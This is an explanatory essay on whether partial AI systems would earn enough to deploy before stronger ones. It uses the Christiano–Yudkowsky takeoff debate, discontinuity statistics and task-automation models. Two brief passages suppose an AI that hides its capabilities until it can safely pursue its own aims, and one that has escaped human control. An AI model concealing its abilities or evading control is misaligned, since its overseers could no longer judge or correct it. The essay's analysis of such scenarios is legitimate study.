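# Would AI Systems Weaker Than Humans Be Valuable Enough to Deploy Early?

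## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Researchers disagree about what the economy will look like when artificial intelligence (AI) first matches people at most kinds of work. Some expect a series of increasingly useful systems, each earning money and changing how people work before a stronger one replaces it. Others think that systems short of human ability will matter comparatively little, and that most of the change will come late and within a short period. Much of the disagreement is about the value of partial AI systems, which can do some of the tasks in human work well enough to use, but not all of them. If partial systems are worth deploying and have large effects, then transformative AI (AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) will probably emerge from an economy that weaker AI has already changed. Researchers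 call the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming effects on the world takeoff.

The best-known case for the gradual view comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Takeoff speeds*, a blog essay, Christiano (2018) argued that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a history on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the dispute to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson expected AI to spread as farming and industry had, through many inventions over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to far superhuman ability in somewhere between a few hours and a few years. Christiano later took the gradualist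 side, but on a much shorter schedule than Hanson's. He and Yudkowsky debated the question directly in late 2021 and did not settle it.

### The argument of 2018

Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of anything is easier to build, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first. He also argued that this weaker AI "would radically transform the world", bringing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the stronger one would. He roughly estimated that if an incredibly powerful AI can double world output in a year, the very powerful AI before it might raise output by 50 percent in a year. He expected the gap between the two to last years, not months or decades.

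Most of the disagreement is over the step from "slightly worse" to "almost as large an impact". Yudkowsky accepts that every technology has precursors and that some measure of progress will look smooth in hindsight, but he denies that the effects people care about must follow the same smooth curve. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a minor journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes, although the rate of progress is the same. Christiano replies that developers, unlike evolution, aim directly at usefulness and will therefore make each version as useful as they can, which is an argument about markets and incentives as much as about AI.

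### The four-year test

"Slow" and "fast" had no agreed meaning. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. By that scale, Christiano's slow takeoff is moderate. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, reports that Tom Davidson, who built a model of takeoff speeds, considers "slow" a misnomer because progress can be gradual at every point and still be frighteningly steep.

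Christiano therefore proposed a test that anyone could check against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He added that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

If output grows by a fraction g each year, it multiplies by (1 + g)ⁿ over n years. Setting this equal to 2 gives the annual growth rate for a doubling time of n years, g = 2^(1/n) − 1. For a four-year doubling, g is about 0.19.

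| Years for output to double | Steady annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 9.1% |
| 4 | 18.9% |
| 2 | 41.4% |
| 1 | 100% |

The top row roughly describes the world today. In April, the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecast world growth of 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.2 percent for 2027. The fund's July update changed these to 3.0 and 3.4 percent, according to a summary by the Australian Industry Group (2026). AI already affects world growth, since demand associated with it offset part of the damage from the war in the Middle East. But growth of 3 percent is about a sixth of the rate needed for the economy to double in four years.

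The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise, any economy that doubled in one year would satisfy the prediction, because it would also have doubled over any four years that included that year. Growth does not have to be steady. If it runs at 10, 15, 22 and 30 percent in successive years, output has doubled, and Christiano's prediction holds whatever comes next. If it runs at 3, 4, 6 and 10 percent and then jumps to 100 percent, output has risen by only a quarter when the one-year doubling starts, and the prediction fails.

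AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for precedents for such a failure in estimates of world output since prehistory. It used a general form of the test, searching for any doubling in n years that did not follow an earlier doubling in 4n years or fewer. The researchers found two apparent cases, neither of them the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled in as few as 4,000 years before, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The rarity of such cases supports Christiano's view, but less than it first seems to, because the figures for those millennia are sparse and the older case coincides with the beginning of agriculture, an upheaval on the scale that people expect from transformative AI. After the 2021 debate, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a slow takeoff, in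 Christiano's sense, at 69 percent.

The test is also a crude way to judge whether partial AI systems are valuable. Output could fail to double in four years either because nobody wanted the weaker systems or because stronger ones followed within eighteen months. World output also counts goods by what people pay for them. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100 and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper to produce. The basket now costs $55. If AI makes the same half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs a little over $50. The second AI is far more capable, but the basket costs only about 9 percent less.

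### Tasks and jobs

Economists who study automation usually divide work into tasks and define a job as the bundle of tasks an employer gives to one worker. An accounts clerk, for instance, reads incoming invoices, matches each to an order, rings suppliers about discrepancies and releases the payments. If a program takes over the matching, it does one of these tasks and the clerk's job remains.

If the program matches an invoice and enters it in the ledger without anyone checking, the firm has automated the task. If the program proposes a match and the clerk checks and accepts it, this is augmentation, in which a person does or checks the work with the help of AI. A firm can use the same program either way, and its choice depends largely on how often the program makes errors and how much they cost.

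Tasks are complements when doing one badly lowers the value of doing the others well. Matching invoices and phoning suppliers are complements, since instant matching helps little if a third of the payments still wait on a phone call. In 2021, Yudkowsky said that researchers could already design a vaccine in about a day, and that an AI that did it in an hour would hardly get the vaccine to patients sooner, because nearly all the remaining time went on getting permission to use it. The AI in his example does its own task superbly but adds little value because the other tasks still delay the vaccine.

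### Four conditions

Christiano's two steps contain several claims, each of which can fail on its own. For weaker AI to change the economy before stronger AI arrives, a weaker system has to exist first. Someone has to gain from using it, even after paying for computing, checking and mistakes. People have to deploy it, and its total effect on the economy has to be large.

Few people dispute that weaker systems come first in some form, but some technologies have no useful halfway stage. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule, and Yudkowsky uses the same example, pointing out that no slightly worse atomic bomb, able to destroy a slightly smaller city, came before the first one.

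A precursor can also exist but have no practical use. Yudkowsky pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its builders had a nearly critical pile of uranium and graphite that produced no useful power. He suspects that AI has a similar threshold, at the point where a system becomes truly general. If he is right, developers might be unable to sell a system just below the threshold at a price that covers its costs, even if its design is very close to that of the system that follows.

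Even a system that would pay for itself may sit unused. Yudkowsky's standard example, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is the driverless car, which can take years to get government approval. He also raised the possibility that an AI with aims of its own might hide how capable it was until it could safely act on them, and growth would look ordinary in the meantime. Christiano did not think regulation could hold back the whole world, since some countries would allow what others forbade, and he listed factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors as industries with plenty of room to grow. His answer is more convincing for goods that countries trade than for housing or medical care, where a permissive government abroad does little for people at home.

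The remaining question is the size of the total effect. A system can succeed commercially without much changing the economy, because the private return is only what its seller or user gains, while aggregate output is what the whole economy produces. Suppose a company sells the invoice-matching program around the world for $10 billion a year. Its customers save $15 billion a year in clerks' time, and the computing costs $2 billion. The company clears $8 billion before its other expenses and the customers are $5 billion better off, so both have good reason to continue.

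World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If the clerks spend every hour they save on other work of equal value, output rises by $13 billion after subtracting the cost of computing, or about one hundredth of one percent. Growth of 19 percent would add nearly $23 trillion in a single year. Even if ordinary growth of 3 percent supplied part of that, the rest would require almost 1,500 new products as successful as this one that year. Doubling output in four years would require even more new products in each of the next three years.

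The example also makes favorable assumptions. If the clerks find no other work, firms process the same invoices with fewer people, so profits rise but world output doesn't. If the program replaces an older one that did the job equally well, the company only gains revenue that its rival loses. Revenue can also understate what AI adds. When several companies sell equivalent systems, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running them, and most of the benefit goes to users. Yudkowsky made this point about AI coding assistants when he and Christiano were looking for something to bet on.

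Firms deploy a system for their own profit, while Christiano's test concerns aggregate output. Many profitable uses could together transform the economy, but only if AI takes on a wide enough range of tasks and the tasks left to people do not become a bottleneck.

### Why the answer matters

The answer determines whether very powerful AI arrives in an economy that AI has already changed or in one that looks ordinary. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes both paths. In the "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off a rapid climb to superhuman ability. In the "turbocharged economy", systems that can carry out increasingly ambitious tasks drive growth in many industries, and people learn by trial and error to manage AI agents of roughly human ability before anything much stronger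 exists.

Different preparations suit the two paths. On the silent path, institutions much like today's will face superhuman AI with little warning, so safety methods have to be ready beforehand. In that case, Forethought prioritizes preparing to automate safety research. On the economic path, governments and companies can test weaker systems and see how they fail, but the people in power and the politics of AI may have changed considerably by the time it matters most. Legal frameworks for AI agents also become more urgent. The essay also describes a path on which AI first changes how people find information and make decisions, which could change society profoundly with little effect on measured output.

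Forethought does not find the case for concentrating on the silent path very compelling. Its researchers argue that technology seldom advances in large jumps and that the AI systems of 2025 already seemed close to the kind that could drive important changes. Christiano also gives the first of these reasons. It is some reason to expect capable precursors, but it does not establish how much anyone will pay for them.

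## Why might weaker versions of an AI system reach the market first?

Christiano expects weaker AI to find customers because investors will look for them. He thinks a very powerful AI would be worth an enormous amount, so many companies will try to build one, and most will want something to sell in the meantime. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that if a company can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much, train an AI that would only transform the world, and take the profits until the stronger one arrived.

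### The half-price project

The argument assumes that the prospect of large profits attracts investment, and that developers spend it on making their systems useful because customers pay for usefulness. It also assumes that spending more produces a better system. Each dollar buys more training every year as chips and software improve, so a weaker system becomes affordable before a stronger one. Investors who recognize this will fund the weaker system as soon as they expect it to earn more than it costs. By the time anyone can raise enough money to build the stronger system, the weaker one is already on sale.

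Suppose that the stronger system's developer spends $20 billion on training, and that the cost of training an AI to a given standard halves every year. Six months earlier, a dollar bought about 71 percent (2^(−1/2)) as much training, so a $10 billion project got about 35 percent as much training as the $20 billion one. If the stronger system takes every customer when it arrives, the weaker one has six months to earn back its $10 billion after running costs. A system that customers need five months to install and test would probably fail to do this, even if they would have paid for it over several years.

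By the same reasoning, somebody could have spent $5 billion six months before the $10 billion project, and so on back to systems that companies can already afford. The sequence has a gap only where a half-price version would earn less than it cost. Christiano does not expect a large gap, so he predicts that investment and revenue will grow together. In 2021, he estimated that the world spent roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and guessed that this would reach trillions before AI transformed the economy. A newcomer could not easily leap ahead at that point, because it would be competing with everything the rest of the industry's spending had already produced.

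Christiano's argument also relies on developers wanting to make money. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. Sales could jump this much only because the company had ignored an obvious source of profit for years. Christiano does not expect competing AI companies to ignore such a gain for long.

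### Informed investors and open markets

Yudkowsky thinks Christiano has described a better-run world than ours. He borrows the term "secret" from the technology investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for something that people could find out but few know. If Christiano is right, the route to powerful AI cannot be such a secret, and nobody can spend $1 billion on the approach that works before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky argues that investors this alert would have had vaccine factories ready before Covid-19.

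Their debate coincided with a fall in share prices over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer. Yudkowsky had read about the company's problems weeks earlier, and he asked why investment in AI should respond sooner and more smoothly than financial markets do. Christiano noted that the stock market had drifted down 2.5 percent over two weeks before dropping 1.5 percent in a few days, which is hardly a sudden collapse. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the wider swings in assets close to Evergrande. His comparison has some force, since a trader can act in seconds with a small sum, while an AI developer needs data centers and specialist staff. But Christiano's argument requires only one well-funded developer that spots the opportunity and chooses to sell the system rather than keep it for its own use.

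There is better evidence that performance rises with spending, at least for language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The largest earlier language model, released about four months before, had 17 billion. Yet commenters on Nuño Sempere's essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* observed that GPT-3's error in predicting text fell roughly in line with the trend from smaller models. This supports Christiano's view of the technology, but customers do not pay for lower prediction error itself, and a steady fall in error could still make a model useful for some job quite suddenly.

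Developers also have to be free to sell what they build. Yudkowsky accepted that a company might make a great deal of money selling a superhuman translation system for six months before much stronger AI appeared, because governments do not regulate translation heavily. He therefore accepts that partial AI systems can be profitable, but denies that their profits must approach the scale of what comes next, or that the technology earning them must be the one that leads to powerful AI.

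### Ninety-five percent of the ideas

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a precursor with 95 percent of the ideas behind a technology may have less than 10 percent of its impact. Ideas must first produce abilities, which must then produce effects in the world, and either step can be abrupt. In each of his examples, the questions that matter for Christiano's argument are whether a weaker version existed, worked, and earned money.

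The first nuclear reactor is the cleanest case of a threshold. Each neutron in its pile of uranium and graphite could split an atom and release more neutrons. Let k be the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each one in the present generation. When k is below 1, a single neutron leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons before the reaction dies out. Raising k from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the total from 100 to 1,000. At 1.001 the reaction no longer dies out, and the number of neutrons doubles about every 693 generations until something stops it. A very small change in the pile therefore produces an enormous change in its behavior.

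Nuclear piles too weak to sustain a chain reaction worked as experiments but had no commercial use. The first pile to cross that threshold, which ran in Chicago in 1942 at about half a watt, had no commercial use either, and engineers needed more than a decade to get from there to commercial electricity. The physics supports Yudkowsky, but crossing the threshold added almost no commercial value at first.

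The airplane was a sudden invention, but weak airplanes also sold in large numbers before strong ones existed, much as Christiano would expect. Yudkowsky says that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not airplanes that flew 80 percent slower, and before the Flyer of 1903 the brothers had flown only gliders, which had no engine and no market. But the Flyer was a poor product too. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that it had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, and that early airplanes flew only hundreds of feet. A nonstop Atlantic crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber in 1919, governments had bought thousands of airplanes that could not cross an ocean.

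Bitcoin is a better example for Yudkowsky. As he notes, no cryptocurrency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas had started a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions. An older digital currency, e-gold, had paying customers until the American authorities took legal action against it. He points out that a version of e-gold that was 10 percent better would have been just as illegal, and that only a design that was hard for regulators to shut down could grow. In this case the law kept the weaker version from making money. But Bitcoin was nearly worthless at first, and in 2010 an early user paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. Its value later rose more because of new users than because of a better design.

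He also asks which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. Here he confuses the value of a weaker product with the success of a weaker competitor. Amazon began by selling only books, and that limited business attracted customers and investors. When most customers choose the leading company, a slightly worse rival can end up with almost nothing, even though its service would have been nearly as useful to them. The same could happen to the half-price AI once the stronger system is on sale, so it matters a great deal how long the weaker one is on the market first.

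Yudkowsky's example from AI is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He says it added little to existing AI techniques yet played far better than the trend suggested. Christiano replied with figures in stones, the unit Go players use for differences in strength, named after the extra stones a weaker player receives at the start of a game. Programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and the first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years earlier.

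The best of DeepMind's next versions was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. At the old pace of roughly 200 points a year, this was 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for extra computing power and for a bias in ratings that come from programs playing themselves, Christiano settled on a lead of about ten years, which he acknowledged was a lot more than his earlier estimate of five. Weaker Go programs worked, but neither they nor AlphaGo earned much money. The episode is therefore better evidence of what a rich laboratory can do in a neglected field than of whether companies would overlook a valuable product.

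### Where jumps happen

Christiano replies that Go programs could improve suddenly because the field had been neglected. Individuals and small groups had written them until a large team arrived with Google's computers. A field can make that kind of jump only while hardly anyone is spending money on it, because once a large team has entered, the next entrant has to beat that team. As a technology becomes more valuable, more people work on it and use up the easy improvements.

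Christiano also expected that a company's R&D would rarely produce something worth far more than the company spent on it. He allowed for ten times as much in cases that people had picked because they succeeded. This allowance is reasonable because if only one project in ten succeeds, that project has to return ten times its own cost for the group to break even. He applied the rule to OpenAI's coding program Codex, which he expected to start with modest revenue and grow steadily.

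This reply's weak point is that it depends on what counts as a field. Many people were working on flight by 1903 if balloons and airships count, but few were working on powered airplanes. After almost any jump, somebody can defend the theory by saying that the particular approach was neglected. Results can also be sudden even when investors are right on average. If they correctly value a one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough, they will spend the right amount on it, but any breakthrough will still arrive all at once.

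Christiano argues that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and takes years of work to catch up. When the stakes are high, people notice the new approach and invest serious money in it well before it overtakes the old one, as he says they did with solar power, digital computers and early cars. He accepts that important technologies sometimes improve in jumps, but says these jumps make up a very small share of all progress.

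### Prototypes and products

Yudkowsky expects the first extremely powerful AI to be a research prototype. He argues that turning prototypes into products takes so long that the most advanced systems will always be some way ahead of anything on sale. He imagines a company whose AI is about to end the world. The same technology could have produced a true driverless car, which regulators would have approved a few years later. The car would have worked and found buyers, but the company runs out of time to sell it.

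He adds that important prototypes often come from poorly funded parts of large fields. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with the world's spending on transport, and many companies were investing in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo. On this view, even trillions of dollars of AI investment would not guarantee that anyone had spent much on the approach that eventually works.

Christiano does not believe that AI prototypes could go straight from useless to world-changing. If they could, he argues, products earning $100 billion a year should also sometimes appear from nowhere. Yudkowsky's explanation for the absence of such products is that regulation and public reluctance block large profits, while an AI that had escaped human control would not need permission. His view therefore allows for ordinary-looking revenue right up to the end, which removes most of the ways the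 two men might have tested their disagreement in advance.

The time between prototype and product varies by industry. An aircraft maker has to build factories and train pilots, while a software company can give customers access to a new model over the internet within days of finishing it. Fast release makes it easier to sell each version of an AI before the next is ready. It also makes sudden jumps in capability more likely, because an idea can become a working system without years of manufacturing.

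### A count of past jumps

Christiano and Yudkowsky could each pick examples that suited them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, was more systematic. The researchers studied 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from the height of buildings to the ratings of chess programs. They measured each jump by how many years early it came:

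size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly progress − years elapsed

In the researchers' example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later it reaches 800. That gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. For trends that grow by a steady percentage, they projected exponential growth instead.

In one study of 38 trends, researchers counted jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and called those of 100 years or more large. Twenty trends had at least one jump, and 15 had a large one. Many of these trends were too patchy to be sure what should have come next. In 12 trends, or 32 percent, at least one large jump was also a clear break with the past. Ten events, including the first atomic bombs, caused all of these clear, large jumps.

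The researchers had searched for technologies likely to show jumps, so they treat their 32 percent as an upper limit. Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history and judging each mainly from its Wikipedia entry. He found big jumps in 12, and guessed that about a third of those, or around 8 percent of the 50, would meet AI Impacts' standard for large, clear jumps. His judgments were quick and subjective, but one would expect a lower figure from a less selective list.

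Grace, who wrote up the results for AI Impacts, calculated that large, clear jumps supplied 14 percent of the total progress in an average trend. This counts slightly against Christiano's view that the share is very small, though the researchers chose these trends for being jumpy. She also found that jumps tend to accompany a lasting change of pace. Fifteen trends sharply changed speed at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. If AI behaves similarly, a system that suddenly becomes valuable may soon have much better competitors.

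The results differ greatly depending on what the researchers measured. They separated measures of how well a technology does its job, such as how much cotton one person can clean of seeds in a day, from features that are desirable but not its main point, such as the size of a ship.

| Type of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps of over 10 years | Jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
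| Features of products | 16 | 13 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Engineers can often greatly improve one feature by sacrificing another. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, putting it some 400 years ahead of the usual projections. According to Grace, it never filled its holds and lost money for years, until its owners sold it and it was used to lay telegraph cable. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record was around one mile, but the shells were small and too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

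Even the atomic bomb looks less like a sudden jump when measured by cost. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. But developing them cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and AI Impacts, relying on weak evidence, found no clear sign that they produced explosions more cheaply. Yudkowsky remarked that the right choice of graph can make even the atomic bomb look like business as usual. Christiano replied that the bomb was a more extreme case than almost any other technology, but he guessed that a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars would have made atomic bombs considerably cheaper for the destruction they caused.

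The study has little evidence on cost, the measure closest to what the market argument is about. Only three of its 38 trends tried to measure overall value, including the price of books and the cost-effectiveness of explosives. None of the three showed a jump, but Grace warns that they were especially hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed one. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, also showed no jump of more than ten years, but they measured performance rather than earnings.

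A threshold measured in years is also hard to meet when a technology is already advancing fast. One commenter on Sempere's essay considered an AI project that suddenly spent $1 trillion when the largest existing projects cost about $100 million. The commenter calculated that, at the rate the computing used in AI was then growing, this ten-thousand-fold increase would put the project slightly less than four years ahead. A ten-year jump would have required an increase of more than ten-billion-fold. A new AI system could therefore transform the economy overnight without counting as a jump in the study.

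The history of the Atlantic telegraph, one of the study's clearest jumps, bears more directly on how investors behave. Before 1858, a message took over a week to cross the ocean by ship. The first cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, although a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month. Demand was well known, since New York had held a parade for the cable, but its promoter, Cyrus Field, could not raise the money for another attempt until 1864, and there was no lasting connection until 1866. The weaker version came first, as Christiano's argument predicts, but its failure scared investors away from funding a better one.

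## What is it worth to automate 90 percent of a job?

A weaker AI system can reach the market first and still earn little if the work it leaves to people costs almost as much as the whole job did. In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was hopeful about this remaining work. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the other 10 percent, which expands to fill the working day and "kind of 10xs their productivity." He had previously said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within years, as Lichtenberg reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026).

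Amodei drew on two older ideas. The first is the Jevons paradox: people may use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently, as the economist William Stanley Jevons observed about coal in the nineteenth century. This is a reason to expect more demand for lawyers as AI makes them faster. The second is Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. This is a reason to expect that lawyers will never become as fast as the AI. Amodei also warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause a "big disruption" before the economy adjusts.

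Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, examined the remark in an essay, *The Last Ten Per Cent*. He asks when the last tenth becomes a better and more productive job, and when the job shrinks and fewer people do it. His answer depends on how the remaining tasks relate to the automated ones, what expertise they require, how firms redesign jobs and how customers respond to lower prices. A partial AI system can be worth buying in either case, since a law firm could use it to serve ten times as many clients or to do the same work with a tenth of its lawyers.

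### How much faster the work gets

Let p be the share of a worker's time that goes on tasks AI can take over. If AI does those tasks instantly and nobody checks them, the job takes 1 − p of the time it used to, so the worker can do it

1/(1 − p)

times as often. At p = 0.9 the speed-up is 10, which is Amodei's figure. It is an upper limit, because it assumes that AI's share of the work takes up none of the worker's time.

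Now suppose the worker checks the AI's work, and checking takes a fraction c of the time the tasks used to take. The whole job then takes (1 − p) + cp of the original time. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, automating 90 percent of the job leaves 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28 of the original time. The speed-up is about 3.6, and the worker spends nearly two thirds of the day checking.

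| Share of the job automated | Speed-up without checking | Speed-up with checking | Working time saved with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 40% |
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 | 72% |
| 99% | 100 | 4.8 | 79% |
| 100% | no limit | 5 | 80% |

When an AI's work has to be checked, a system that does 90 percent of a job saves nine tenths as much time as one that does all of it, whereas without checking the last few percent seem to matter more than everything before them. A developer whose AI needs checking could therefore gain more by making its work easier to check than by extending it to more tasks. At 90 percent automation, halving the checking time raises the speed-up from 3.6 to 5.3, a larger gain than automating the last tenth of the job would bring.

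The speed-up also exaggerates the value of the last few percent to a firm that needs only a fixed amount of work. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year processing invoices and has no more invoices to process. If the automated work needs no checking, automating 90 percent of it saves $900,000, and automating the rest saves another $100,000. The unlimited speed-up at 100 percent adds value beyond that only if somebody wants many more invoices processed.

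### Where the saved time goes

A firm makes these savings only if it can combine the remaining work into fewer jobs. If ten accounts clerks each have a tenth of their old work left, the firm can give all of it to one clerk. But if cameras did nine tenths of a lifeguard's watching, ten swimming pools would still need ten lifeguards, because nobody knows when or where a swimmer will need rescuing. The cameras might prevent drownings, but the pools would spend almost as much on wages as before. Similarly, a mostly self-driving car saves hardly anything in wages if a driver has to stay in it.

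Many jobs fall somewhere between these two. A small business whose bookkeeper has four hours of work left each week might hire a part-time bookkeeper or an outside firm, but they would have to catch up on what had happened since their last visit. Gans (2026) models this problem in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*. Dividing a job saves expensive workers from doing simple tasks, but each person who takes over a piece has to reconstruct the earlier work. In his model, automation splits a job if the machine has standardized connections to other work, and can widen it if running the machine requires knowledge that the jobholder already has. AI that makes handovers easier can also change who does what, even if it automates none of the tasks, so it might help firms pool work that they previously could not.

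Some of the time AI saves may never lower costs or raise sales. Gans gives the example of a software engineer who uses AI to get through routine debugging and spends the extra hours refining a tool for the pleasure of it. The engineer's pay and official hours stay the same.

Where firms can pool the remaining work, the number of people they employ depends on demand. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas imagines a company with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten a day and customers still want only ten a day in total, the company dismisses nine workers, but if lower prices attract enough new buyers, it hires more workers.

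Whether employment rises or falls depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If workers become s times as productive, the price falls in proportion, and ε stays constant, then sales grow by a factor of s^ε and the number of workers changes by a factor of s^(ε − 1). With the speed-up of 3.6 from the checking example, employment falls by almost half if ε is 0.5, stays the same if ε is 1, and nearly doubles if ε is 1.5.

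Wages are only part of most prices, however, which makes it harder for rising demand to preserve jobs. Suppose that wages account for 40 percent of a product's price and the AI costs nothing. Cutting the labor in each unit by 72 percent then lowers the price by only 29 percent. Sales would have to grow 3.6 times to keep everyone employed, which would require a price elasticity of demand of about 3.7. Few products are likely to have demand that responsive. Amodei's picture therefore fits most manufacturing less well than it fits services that consist mostly of skilled labor and that many people want but cannot now afford.

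Automating part of a job can raise pay while reducing employment. Gans describes work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on the effects of automating the easier or the harder parts of an occupation. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with handling unusual cases and dealing with clients, so fewer people qualify for the job and those who do can earn more. If software takes over the hardest part instead, more people can do what remains, which tends to lower wages and may raise employment.

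### When one bad task spoils the rest

In many jobs, doing one task faster or better changes the value of the others, which we have ignored so far. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer published a model of O-ring production, in which the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so one failure can ruin the whole product. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

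Suppose a product requires ten tasks, each done at a quality of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The quality of the product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Perfecting one task raises it only to 0.39. Perfecting nine raises it to 0.9, and perfecting the last raises it to 1. Each improvement is worth more than the one before because it multiplies a higher starting quality. Even so, the first nine improvements provide 85 percent of the total gain.

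The last task's share of the total gain depends on how well people do the tasks. If they do each of the ten at a quality of 0.5, the product's quality starts at about 0.001, and perfecting nine tasks raises it to 0.5. The last task then provides half of the total gain. O-ring production gives some support to the idea that value comes late, but mainly where people perform badly at the tasks AI cannot yet do. Mediocre automation can also make the product worse. If people do all ten tasks at 0.9, the product's quality is 0.35. If AI takes over nine of them at 0.8, it drops to 0.12.

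Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add to Kremer's model a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. They call this the focus mechanism. As Imas sets out the model, the quality of a task is proportional to the time spent on it. With n tasks, h hours and a skill level of a, the worker does each task at a quality of ah/n, and output is

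(ah/n)ⁿ.

If machines of quality θ take over k tasks, output becomes

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Comparing the two expressions shows that output rises if θ, the machines' quality as a fraction of the worker's original quality, exceeds ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k). In a job with ten tasks, a machine that takes over one task needs to be only 39 percent as good as the worker was, while machines that take over nine need to be 77 percent as good. A firm can therefore gain from AI that does each task worse than its staff did.

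If the machines are exactly as good as the worker was, automating nine tasks multiplies output by ten. This matches Amodei's figure, but here the worker makes the same number of products, each worth ten times as much. That assumes the worker does the last task ten times better by spending ten times as long on it. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the gain is about threefold. If the worker already does the task at 0.9 of the best possible standard, extra care can add at most 11 percent, and the time would be better spent making more products.

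Under the same assumption, automating only six of the ten tasks multiplies output by 39, far more than automating nine does. With four tasks left, the worker does each of them two and a half times as well as the machine would, so automating another one would lower output. These figures are not forecasts, but the reasoning behind them is sound. When AI is only about as good as a hurried person, it can be better to leave several tasks to someone who now has time to do them well.

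Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles, even when the technology improves smoothly. Kremer's numbers show why. Suppose a product would earn $1 million a year if all ten tasks were done perfectly, but earns about $349,000 with each done at a quality of 0.9. The firm can rent tools for nine of the tasks at $60,000 a year each. If the tools have a quality of 0.998, renting all nine would add about $535,000 a year and cost $540,000, so the firm rents none. At 0.999, they would add about $543,000, so it rents all nine. Any smaller set would cost more than it adds. A single tool, for example, would add only $38,000.

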